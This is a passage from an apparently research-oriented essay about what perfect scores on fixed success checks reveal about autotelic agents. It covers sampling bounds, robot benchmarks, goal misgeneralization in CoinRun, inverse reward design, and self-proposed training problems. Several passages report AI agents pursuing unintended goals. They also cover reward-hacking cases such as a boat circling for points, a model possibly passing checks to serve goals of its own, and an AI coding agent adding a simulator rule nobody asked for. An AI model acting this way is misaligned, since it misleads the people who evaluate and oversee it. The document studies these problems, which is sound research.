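If an agent passes every check on a list, and no check passes a failed attempt, then the agent has reached each listed goal at least once under the test conditions. The score alone does not show that the agent will reach similar goals that nobody checked, that it will reach the listed goals again when conditions change, or that the listed goals are goals the agent itself has. People usually want to conclude more from a full score than it shows, but each of these further conclusions needs different extra evidence.

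### From checked goals to unchecked ones

A tester can infer a lot about untested goals if the tested ones were chosen at random. Suppose the tester draws 69 goals at random from a very large collection, and the agent passes them all. If the agent fails a share *p* of the collection, the probability of a full score is (1 − *p*)⁶⁹. This drops to 5% at *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/69), or about 4.25%. An agent with a higher failure rate would get a full score less than one time in 20, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4.25%. In a collection of 10,000 goals, the agent could still fail up to about 425.

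| Goals drawn at random, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 69 | 4.25% |
| 264 | 1.13% |
| 299 | 1.00% |

The calculation works even for goals that tend to succeed or fail together, as slicing and dicing might, because the randomness comes from how the tester draws the goals. But the tester needs a collection of goals to draw from, and the limit applies only to that collection.

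Colas and colleagues included every simple pairing of an action with a suitable object in their 69 kitchen goals, so a full score shows success on all those pairs without statistical inference. The 4.25% figure has no basis for other goals, because the 69 were not drawn at random. The recipe is the list's only evidence about longer goals, and most runs of the full LMA3 couldn't complete it despite their near-perfect scores, so doing well on the short goals was a poor guide to completing it.

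Extrapolating from a hand-made list can still be reasonable. If an agent can slice potatoes and apples, it can probably learn to slice a carrot, since the game uses the same command for each. That prediction relies on knowing how the game works, and passing more checks of the same type would add little support for it.

### What 264 block arrangements covered

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) uses a longer list in a world where the possible goals are easier to count. An autotelic agent controls a simulated robot arm with five blocks on a table. The agent's goals are arrangements of the blocks. Three yes-or-no facts describe each of the 10 pairs of blocks: whether the two are close, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. These 30 facts allow 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) descriptions. Most are impossible, since two blocks can't each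 be above the other, and only about 70,000 describe arrangements that the blocks can physically form.

The researchers considered the set of reachable arrangements hard to compute in advance, so they defined 11 classes by hand that people can describe easily, such as a stack of four blocks, or a pyramid of three beside a tower of two. Each class contains between 10 and 120 arrangements. Each test used 24 arrangements picked at random from every class, 264 in all.

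A run that passed all 264 would support an upper limit of about 1.1% on the failure rate, averaged over the 11 classes. But the classes contain at most 11 × 120 = 1,320 arrangements, less than 2% of the 70,000. An agent could in principle pass the whole test and fail on every arrangement outside the classes.

The study's results show how much the choice of classes matters. Some agents trained alone, while others occasionally received suggested goals from a simulated partner. The agents that trained alone mastered arrangements they could discover by random exploration, but not high stacks or combinations of structures. They even came across pairs of two-block towers but didn't learn to rebuild them reliably. If the list had left out the hard classes, these agents would probably have come close to a full score, and the score would not have shown that they couldn't build a tower of four.

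With suggestions in only 0.2% of training episodes, the agents did well across the 11 classes. Akakzia and colleagues conclude that such an agent can "master all possible semantic configurations", which goes beyond what they tested. The agent's design gives some support to a broader claim, because its neural network treats the blocks as interchangeable. An agent that can stack them in one order should therefore be able to stack them in the other 119. The design gives less reason to expect success on arrangements with a different shape.

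The researchers could have drawn a sample from nearly the whole space, because their simulated partner chose its suggestions from a map of arrangements, which a program had built by moving blocks around a grid. Of 264 arrangements drawn at random from 70,000, only about five would belong to the 11 classes, and many of the others would have no convenient name. Such a sample would support a claim about everything the agent can build, but the hand-made classes are more informative about what a person might ask it to build.

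### From one success to a general skill

In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues define a skill as a goal and a policy for reaching it. The kitchen agents fit this definition only loosely, because their stored commands don't depend on the current state. In a kitchen that never changes, running the same check 100 times would provide no more information than running it once.

An agent that plays back commands and an agent that has learned to look for the knife would both pass the original check. If someone moved the knife from the counter into a closed drawer, only the second agent would succeed. The first would fail to pick it up, and could then cut nothing.

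Research on robots shows how large the difference can be. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) re-examined LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Robot models score over 90% on LIBERO, but its test tasks differ from its training tasks only by barely visible shifts in where the objects start. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units. The newer π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4.

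The robots' movements explain these failures. One robot was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty space. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

The last result shows that an agent can pass even a varied check for the wrong reason. A robot that ignores its instructions will appear to handle rephrased ones perfectly. To test for this, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced the target object named in the instruction with another from the same scene. The models still carried out the original task.

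Success under one kind of change is also little evidence of success under another. *w*²VLA, the robot model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), succeeded 88.6% of the time when the researchers rephrased its instructions, which was no worse than with the original wording. When they put the objects in a new layout, its success rate fell to 67.3%. A separate planner turns each instruction into a standard form before passing it to the part of the model that moves the arm. This protects the model against unfamiliar wording but doesn't help it reach for an object in an unfamiliar place.

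Averages can conceal such differences. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO, although it solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. The paper also tests more directly what a robot model responds to. Its own model takes object positions as an input, and the researchers altered those positions without changing the scene. The robot's behaviour changed accordingly, which playback of a memorised movement couldn't explain.

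### From ability to goal

An agent that reaches a goal set by a tester has shown that it can do so on request, but not that it would choose that goal on its own. In the potion-brewing game described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned the recipes almost perfectly, but chose which potions to practise quite differently from people.

In another example, from the kitchen scores, some of the passes that oracle relabeling added came from sequences stored under other descriptions. The agent had done what those test goals described, but the goals weren't yet in L.

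An agent may also pursue a goal on its own initiative and pass the check every time, even though the goal isn't the one the tester had in mind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

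Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The agent hadn't memorised a route, because it had to deal with the obstacles in a great variety of program-generated levels. A full score on those levels would have been good evidence of skill at the game, but no evidence that the agent's goal was the coin.

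To distinguish a wrong goal from a lost ability, the researchers compared two explanations of a trajectory τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule without one:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here R ranges over possible reward functions, d over possible fixed rules, and η is the prior probability of each. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation fits better, it is pursuing something else. The researchers tried this in a small grid maze with a policy that always reached a fixed goal. When they moved the goal, a policy that returned to the goal's old location still had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. When they moved the start instead, a policy that had memorised the route got stuck, and its probability of being goal-directed was 0.07. Both policies would have passed the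 same check in the original maze. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

It can be hard to identify the substitute goal. The coin had always been beside a wall during training, so the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall rather than moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going. But the agent's critic, a separate component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the component that chooses actions had therefore learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

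The tester's goal may also be less definite than it seems. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake if the goal was to find lines, but not if it was to find yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals.

An agent's goal can differ from the tester's without being worthless. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with people, whom evolution selected for reproductive success but who tend to care more about things like food and love. Few people would call love a pointless goal just because evolution selected for something else. An agent's goal needs to be judged separately, whether or not it matches the tester's.

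### Why behaviour doesn't determine the goal

Suppose one reward function gives 1 for touching the coin and another gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so both functions reward the same successful runs. No number of additional levels of the same type would distinguish them.

This problem was already known in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh (2016), who divide the ambiguity into a harmless kind and a serious kind. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best course of action, so failing to detect the doubling is harmless. The serious ambiguity is between reward functions that favour the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere, such as a reward for reaching the coin and a reward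 for reaching the right-hand end.

Autotelic agents are partly protected against this. LMA3 writes its goals in ordinary words, so a researcher can read them instead of inferring them from behaviour. But in the survey's terms, a goal's meaning also depends on the agent's reward function, which determines what counts as reaching the goal, and on its policy, which determines what the agent does about it. The words "cut a yellow potato" can be clear even when the language model that judges success accepts a trajectory in which the agent only picks the potato up. In CoinRun, the reward function was exactly right, but the policy still took the agent somewhere other than the goal.

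Even an agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to keep as many patients healthy as possible. Among its usual patients, treatment A works for 40% and treatment B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure.

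Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that both fit everything observed so far. In one, B would work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The AI's past choices don't show which model it uses, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will prescribe.

The uncertainty grows if the AI's goal might also differ from the outcome that the doctors record. Bellot and colleagues measure the AI's preference for B as the benefit it expects from B minus the benefit it expects from A, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the goal is known, past behaviour implies a preference for B of at least −0.4. If the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time when the records count a patient as healthy, the lower limit falls to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, so past behaviour doesn't narrow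 down the AI's preference at all. These results assume an idealised agent that always maximises its expected benefit, and real systems may be less consistent.

### Inferring the goals of language models

Goals are particularly hard to attribute to a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with a dog near unattended food. Most people would assume the dog wants the food, and can then use its beliefs to predict what it will do. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two predict the same behaviour. There may be no fact about which combination is correct.

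Some researchers try to reconstruct a reward function from a model's outputs. *IR³* (2026) does this by comparing a model trained on human feedback with a baseline. It assumes that the trained model's probability π_E of giving response τ to prompt x depends on the baseline probability π₀ and a reward R:

π_E(τ | x) = π₀(τ | x) · exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

β is a scaling constant and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives R = β log(π_E/π₀) + β log Z(x), so a response has a high reward if training made it much more likely. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the model's behaviour. The paper acknowledges the more general problem that several reward functions can produce the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the range of possible reward functions by including failures in the reconstruction,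 and claims a provable improvement.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it tried to reach a goal square in a grid maze. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, which is evidence that it was not relying on memorised routes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

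The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. A check that records only whether the model reached the goal square would not detect this behaviour.

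It is too early to conclude that the model has a goal of collecting keys, because its instructions explained what keys and doors were, and it may have assumed that the key would matter. For further evidence, the researchers trained probes, which are separate models that extract information from the language model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves broadly agreed with these maps. This supports the claim that it was pursuing the goal square, but the researchers had set that goal and knew what to look for, and it would be harder to find a goal that nobody had set.

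The same paper adds that a system whose goals differ from the tester's might behave as the tester wishes because doing so serves its own goals. Its full score would then result from those goals, and adding more checks of the same sort might only produce more passes.

### What more varied checks would add

Researchers found many of these problems by varying the test, and more varied checks help most with changed conditions. If the tester moved the furniture and ingredients in the kitchen at random before each attempt, an agent that only plays back commands would soon start to fail. The tester would have to vary each kind of condition that matters and report the results for each separately, since a single average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Including a few impossible or meaningless instructions would also help check that the agent is responding to what it is told.

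Varied checks also make it safer to generalise to similar goals. Adding stacks and pyramids to a test of close pairs reveals failures that the shorter list would miss. But putting a numerical limit on the failure rate still requires drawing goals at random from a defined collection, and even a thousand goals that a designer happened to think of are not a random sample.

The benefit is more limited for identifying the agent's goal. Each new condition can rule out goals that would produce different behaviour there, as moving the coin ruled out the coin as the goal. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing a competent agent in several environments can narrow the range of predictions about what it will do in a new one. However, the tester has to think of an alternative goal before designing a condition that distinguishes it from the intended one, so alternatives that nobody has thought of may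 remain possible.

Agents can also pass by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it, but the coin was often in the agent's path. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards.

There is evidence that varying an agent's training can correct its goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, as an agent trained to find cheese near one corner kept using the location as a guide until the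 cheese appeared across quite a large region. Varying the checks after training would reveal a wrong goal but not correct it. An autotelic agent that never sees the checks has to get the necessary variety from its environment and its own practice.

Success on requested goals, however many are tested, does not show which goals an agent would choose on its own, because the tester chooses them. An agent could slice, cook and refrigerate everything in the kitchen on request, whatever the layout or wording, and still spend every unsupervised episode moving the same apple back and forth.

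## Why fixed checks give no credit for unanticipated goals

If the agent that moves an apple back and forth instead spent its unsupervised time on something valuable that no tester had thought of, its check score would be the same. This is why the broad agent in the toy example got no credit for its 90 extra goals. How serious this problem is depends on how much designers can anticipate and whether a score can indirectly reflect goals they didn't anticipate.

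### How a goal drops out of the score

A success check is a program, so someone has to decide which trajectories count as success before the program can exist. Designers who write checks one at a time can do this only for goals they have thought of. If the agent learns some other goal, its score doesn't change.

This affects what the agent learns if someone trains it on the score. Let p(c) be the agent's chance of passing check *c*. Practising *g* is then worth

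(1/|C|) Σ_{c ∈ C} [p(c) after practising g − p(c) before]

to the agent, and no term in the sum refers to *g* itself. Practising *g* pays only if it makes the agent better at something on the list. Even then, the agent does better to practise whatever improves those listed skills fastest.

LMA3 never trained on the 69 checks, so it had no such incentive. But researchers can create the same pressure when they choose between agents. If a laboratory builds ten versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest check score, it will tend to discard versions that spent their time on other things, even though none of them trained on the checks.

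This argument does not show that unlisted goals are valuable. If the list contains every goal worth having (V ⊆ C), fixed checks miss nothing valuable. That assumption may be reasonable for a parcel-sorting machine, but it would remove much of the reason for building an autotelic agent.

### New methods and new purposes

Fixed checks accommodate new methods better than new goals, because many of them test only the outcome. A program that tests for a sliced potato will pass any sequence of commands that produces one, including a sequence its author would never have thought of.

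An outcome check also passes methods that its designer would have ruled out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more, and a racing boat that circles to collect points instead of winning the race. A new method therefore does not always deserve credit, but the score can at least reflect the method's results.

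Fixed checks can't measure success at a purpose their designers didn't anticipate. If an agent sliced a potato to make a printing stamp, it would get credit for the slicing but not for the stamp.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The island study by Cloos and colleagues contains good examples of both. Each of the 13 agents in the main experiment was Claude Code, a coding assistant, running the language model Claude Opus 4.7 and connected to a simulated body. It received a text description of every object and its position, and could move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island had 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire.

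The agents' instructions described a curious, easily bored character rather than a task. Each time an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to carry on with whatever it wanted to do. Every hour, the researchers restored the island to its starting state and cleared the agent's conversation, so only the agent's own files carried over. Five more agents without the character description took up a similar range of activities. Agents built on two other companies' models did much less, so the variety depended heavily on the model.

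In the later one-hour tests on four measurable goals, the researchers compared these agents with 13 novices that used the same model but had empty memory files.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
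| Build the tallest tower | Similar to novices | Similar to experienced agents |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |

The groups are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result on five-block towers. If experience made no difference, the experienced agents would lead by at least this much about 2% of the time. They showed no gain on the tallest tower, perhaps because an hour is long enough for a novice to learn what that goal requires.

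### A throw the designers didn't know about

The throwing goal looks very hard from the ground, because even a vertical throw at maximum speed falls short of the top of the Spire. During their 30 hours, several agents had found that a block thrown while the agent is rising in a jump keeps the agent's upward speed and flies much higher. The paper gives the number of these agents as six in one passage and seven in another.

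Cloos and colleagues did not know that their simulator allowed this. They had used an AI coding agent to write the island program, and the agent had, without being asked, added a rule that thrown objects inherit part of the thrower's velocity.

Agent 9 worked out the rule by experiment. According to its notes, a gentle throw from the ground rose 8.77 units, while the same throw in mid-jump reached 25.62, well above the Spire's 20. It then predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as high as one from the ground, tried it, and measured 8.07.

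To see how much the technique mattered for the throwing goal, the researchers erased every mention of it from agent 1's memory. Agent 1 then took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. They tested only this one agent, with five runs per goal, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other agents.

The check gave full credit for a method its designers had never imagined, because it specified a result and ruled out only one way of reaching it. Requiring the agent to throw with both feet on the ground would have seemed harmless to anyone who didn't know about the rule, but it would have made the check reject the best solution.

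Before the throw became a means to another goal, agent 9 first tried it to find out whether a block inherits the thrower's speed. None of the four scores measured whether an agent had found that out. The throwing score measured only what an agent could later do with the answer.

### What the four scores left out

Much of what the agents did in their 30 hours had no corresponding check. Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, choosing shapes not on its list of earlier ones. Agent 9 used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up blocks as bowling pins. After it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood where the hour hand would be.

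Some of these goals would have been easy to check. Agent 13 set itself the goal of putting a cube on each of the island's eleven flat-topped hills in one session, which it called the "Grand Slam". A programmer could write a check for this in minutes, but the test didn't include one because the agent came up with the goal itself.

Other goals are harder to turn into a program. A check could compare the positions of the blocks with a heart shape, but the same heart would pass whether the agent built it as a memorial or a decoration. A program the agent writes may also be wrong. Agent 10's program reported 50 successful cycles of juggling two blocks. The agent noticed that the sequence had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to go up and come down, and cancelled the record.

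The researchers know about these activities because they watched replays, listed the kinds of activity they saw, and had a language model label the recordings. Because they wrote the list after seeing the behaviour, it could include activities nobody had predicted. But the researchers acknowledge that a fixed set of labels limits how much variety they can measure. The list does have catch-all entries such as "other building", which record that something else happened but not what it was.

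Even if the drawings and games were worth something, an agent that spent its 30 hours practising towers and throws instead would have scored at least as well.

### Building checks from a vocabulary

Designers can write a small vocabulary and let a program combine its terms into more goals than anyone could list, instead of writing checks one at a time. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* for XLand, a family of simulated games in which players move around a 3D world and handle coloured objects.

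The vocabulary consists of predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state, such as whether a player is holding a purple sphere. Each predicate applies one of a few relations (near, on, seeing, holding, or the negation of one of these) to players, objects or floors. A goal is a list of options, and each option is a set of predicates that must all be true at once. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. If φ(s) is 1 when a predicate is true in state *s* and 0 when it is false, the reward for goal *g* is

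r_g(s) = max over options [ min over the predicates in that option φ(s) ]

The minimum over an option's predicates is 1 only if every predicate is true, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option succeeds. Stooke and colleagues count more than 10¹⁸ goals made of three options with three predicates each, drawn from about 200 predicates.

Each of these goals has a check, though nobody thought of most of them individually, which weakens the argument as first stated. Agent 13's Grand Slam is the same sort of goal, since a predicate for "a cube is on this hill" would make it a single option with eleven predicates.

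If two states agree on every predicate, every goal built from those predicates gives them the same reward. For example, if all 12 cubes lie close enough together for every pair to count as near, a heart and a sailboat made from them could agree on every XLand predicate. No combination of predicates would then reward one and not the other. XLand's rewards also depend only on the current state. Agent 1 once challenged itself to hop around a ring of eight blocks without touching the ground, and checking this requires the whole trajectory.

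A richer vocabulary can include shapes and sequences, but someone has to see the need for them first. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, then translated by hand the resulting 98 games into programs that compute a score from a record of play. They started with an existing language for describing planning problems, but had to extend it as they went because it had no clear way to express some elements of the games. They could make these extensions only because they had already seen the games.

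The data also allow a rough estimate of how much a fixed list would miss. The programs contain 126 structures, meaning patterns such as "the agent holds an object" with the particular object left out. Of these, 63 appear only once, and together they make up about 12% of all uses. The standard Good–Turing estimate takes that share as the probability that the next use will be a structure that hasn't appeared before. So if similar people invented more games in the same room, roughly one use in eight would involve a structure missing from a list based on the first 98 games. Many of the missing structures would probably be new combinations of existing predicates, so a vocabulary of predicates could still express them.

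Combining terms from a vocabulary at random mostly produces poor goals, so Davidson and colleagues trained a model to generate games that resemble the human ones. Other people rated its games about as highly as the human ones when they were of kinds that participants had already invented. Games of kinds that no participant had invented scored about 1.4 points lower for human-likeness and 1.0 lower for fun, on five-point scales. The vocabulary could express new kinds of games, but the model was less reliable at identifying which of them people would like.

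At the extreme, a vocabulary could refer to the exact position of every object at every moment. Every physical arrangement would then have a possible check, but a test could include only a tiny fraction of them. Even with XLand's 10¹⁸ goals, a test of a million goals chosen at random would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of including any particular goal. An agent that discovered a valuable goal within the vocabulary would almost certainly get no credit for it, unless the tester wrote the check after learning what the agent had found.

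### When unlisted goals help with listed ones

A defender of fixed checks could also say that unlisted goals get credit indirectly. An agent that plays, explores and experiments learns how its world works, which should help it with whatever the tester asks for. In the formula for the value of practising *g*, the changes in p(c) would then be positive for many checks.

The island results partly support this. Nobody told the agents to practise for the four goals, but their experience clearly helped with three. Erasing single techniques shows that some of the benefit came from particular discoveries, such as the mid-jump throw and making new blocks by throwing the rock.

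But the comparison was with novices, so it shows only that 30 hours of self-directed activity is better preparation than none. Testing whether pursuing unlisted goals is a good way to raise the score would require a third group that had spent the 30 hours practising the four listed goals. That group would probably do better on most of them, though it might never have discovered the mid-jump throw.

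The indirect benefit is also inconsistent. When the researchers erased the mid-jump throw from agent 1's memory, the agent threw much worse but put more objects on the Spire. They suggest it went back to placing objects by hand, which is slower but more reliable. Experience can also lower a score, as agent 7's false belief about stacking did.

Even when pursuing an unanticipated goal improves an agent's score on a fixed check, the score rewards the skill gained and not the goal itself. Suppose drawing constellations makes an agent better at placing blocks, which helps it build towers. Its tower score would rise by the same amount after any other exercise that improved its placing equally in the same time. An agent trained on that score would draw constellations only as long as nothing else improved its towers faster. The score would still omit any value the constellations had for their own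 sake.

### Reading a list in the light of what its authors had in mind

Inverse reward design is an account of why designers leave things out and how an agent should interpret the omission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to encounter lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through the lava.

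They propose that the robot should treat the function as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she had in mind. Let M be that environment, w̃ the weights in the reward function she wrote, and w* the weights that would express what she really wants. The features φ(ξ) describe a trajectory ξ, for example by how much grass it crosses. The model assumes that Alice is likely to write a function that leads to good behaviour in M:

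P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here E is the average over the trajectories the robot would follow in M if it used w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible w*.

If M contains no lava, the lava feature is 0 on every trajectory, so the lava weight in w* is always multiplied by 0. Alice would have been equally likely to write the same function whether she hated lava, loved it or didn't care. So her function provides no direct evidence of how she feels about lava, and the robot should be as uncertain about that as before.

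The same reasoning applies to a list of checks. Suppose that before seeing the list, we think the designers are equally likely to value a tidy kitchen or not. If they thought of checking for tidiness, they might omit the check 20% of the time if they value tidiness and 100% of the time if they don't. If the check is absent, they are then five times as likely not to value tidiness as to value it. If they never thought of the check, they would omit it either way, so its absence is no evidence about whether they value tidiness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so, but this inference works only if the speaker had the alternative in mind.

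Colas and colleagues made the kitchen list with a verb-and-object method that could not have generated "tidy up", so the absence of that goal from the list is very weak evidence that they considered tidying worthless. A score that gives tidying zero credit still treats it as if they had judged it worthless.

Inverse reward design shows where the designers' instructions stop being informative, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next because it doesn't show which unforeseen possibilities are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine it with cautious planning, so their robot avoids terrain it is uncertain about. This is sensible when the terrain might be lava, but an autotelic agent that avoided everything its designers hadn't foreseen would have little left to discover.

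Later work tries to get more information from designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines reward functions that designers write separately for several environments. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the system ask the designer to choose between candidate reward functions. They point out that the usual approach, adjusting a reward function until the agent behaves well, guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment. Both methods can reveal wishes that a single reward function would have missed, but someone, or some program, still has to come up with the environments and candidates to ask about.

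### Lists as incomplete contracts

Limited foresight is only part of the explanation. In economics and law, an incomplete contract doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation that might arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, partly because people leave out things they do foresee when the details would take too long to write down or no court could verify them.

Lists of checks have the same kinds of gap. Davidson and colleagues already had the games they were modeling, so they didn't have to anticipate them. They still excluded two games as too complex to model, and their program for scoring play doesn't cover a few rarely used predicates. They also say it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal as abstract as doing well in school. A designer could anticipate that goal and still have no check for it.

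Incomplete contracts create a similar incentive. A builder whose contract pays only for the items it lists has less reason to spend time on anything else. Builders often do unlisted work anyway, out of pride or because they hope the client will recommend them. A check score gives an agent no such motive, so any would have to come from another part of its training.

People can also fill gaps in an agreement after something unforeseen happens. A builder who finds an old well under the planned kitchen can call the client, and if they go to court, a judge can ask what they would reasonably have agreed. A list of checks fixed before the test has no such procedure. Cloos and colleagues did something closer to the judge's job when they watched the replays and named the activities they saw, but nothing they found could change the four scores.

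## Why fixed checks do not penalize checkable but pointless goals

Fixed checks also do not lower an agent's score for pointless goals, which is why the cluttered agent in the toy example kept its perfect score. Such goals go unnoticed in a test, but training can produce more of them, because many systems that invent their own problems earn reward for any problem that a program can verify and that is neither too easy nor too hard.

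### Achievement and worth

The result of a success check does not depend on whether the goal was worth achieving. A few lines of code that compare two step numbers could perfectly check the goal of putting an apple down exactly three steps after picking it up. Far more people want a tidy kitchen, but a check for one would be much harder to get right.

Mathematics is a good place to study this difference because its checks are so reliable. Mathematicians can write theorems and proofs in a language such as Lean, whose compiler verifies each step. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han et al., 2026) describes a short script that generated and verified an equation containing Euler's identity, the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function. The two terms on the left each equal 1 and the right-hand side equals 2, so the equation is correct, but it is just an elaborate way of writing 1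 + 1 = 2.

Li and colleagues sort the output of a theorem generator into false, trivial and valuable statements. A proof checker separates the false statements from the rest, but they prove in a mathematical model that even a perfect checker does not help the generator learn which true statements are valuable. The generator has to learn that from examples of valuable mathematics. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar limit in practice. A computer can easily test a conjectured inequality by searching a table of mathematical objects for counterexamples, but people still have to judge whether the conjecture is new and interesting.

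Checks are still necessary. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the output of short Python programs that it wrote itself. Before training, it predicted about 14% correctly. When a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%. Without the filter, it fell below 1% under every reward they tried. The filter ensured that each problem had a definite answer, which training evidently needed, but it would also admit pointless programs, such as one that adds 1 to a number fifty times.

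In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built something close to a cluttered agent, which partly answers the earlier objection, open to a defender of the check score, that nobody had built one. They gave a small language model the ability to run code and to read and write files, then let it choose its own tasks over several runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. They report that it solved its tasks very well but chose them badly, and they attribute the choices to exercises that are common in its training data. The model also sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same task again.

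A calculator has some use, but a second program for recognising square numbers adds very little to the first. A programmer could check every one of these tasks, so the agent's completion rate on its self-chosen tasks would look excellent. The study is qualitative and uses a small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Pointless goals can lower a check score indirectly by using up practice time, but valuable goals that the checks don't cover would lower it just as much if they took the same time.

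### How training can multiply pointless goals

Many recent systems train on problems that they invent. One model, the proposer, writes a problem, and another, the solver, attempts it several times. Programmed checks decide which attempts succeed. If the solver succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, a common reward for the proposer is

r = 1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and no reward otherwise.

It makes sense to reward the proposer for problems that the solver solves only some of the time, because the solver learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. But the reward is the same for every problem with that success rate, whether the problem is a useful lemma or a jumble of symbols that happens to have a proof.

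Training then favours whichever kind of problem most often has the right difficulty. As an invented example, suppose 20% of a proposer's useful lemmas have the right difficulty, compared with 60% of its padded ones. If the problems of the right difficulty are equally hard in both groups, padded lemmas receive three times as much reward on average. The proposer will drift towards padding even if it began with mostly useful lemmas. This reward can therefore increase the proportion of pointless goals with each round, which a test alone does not do.

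### A model that invents theorems to practise on

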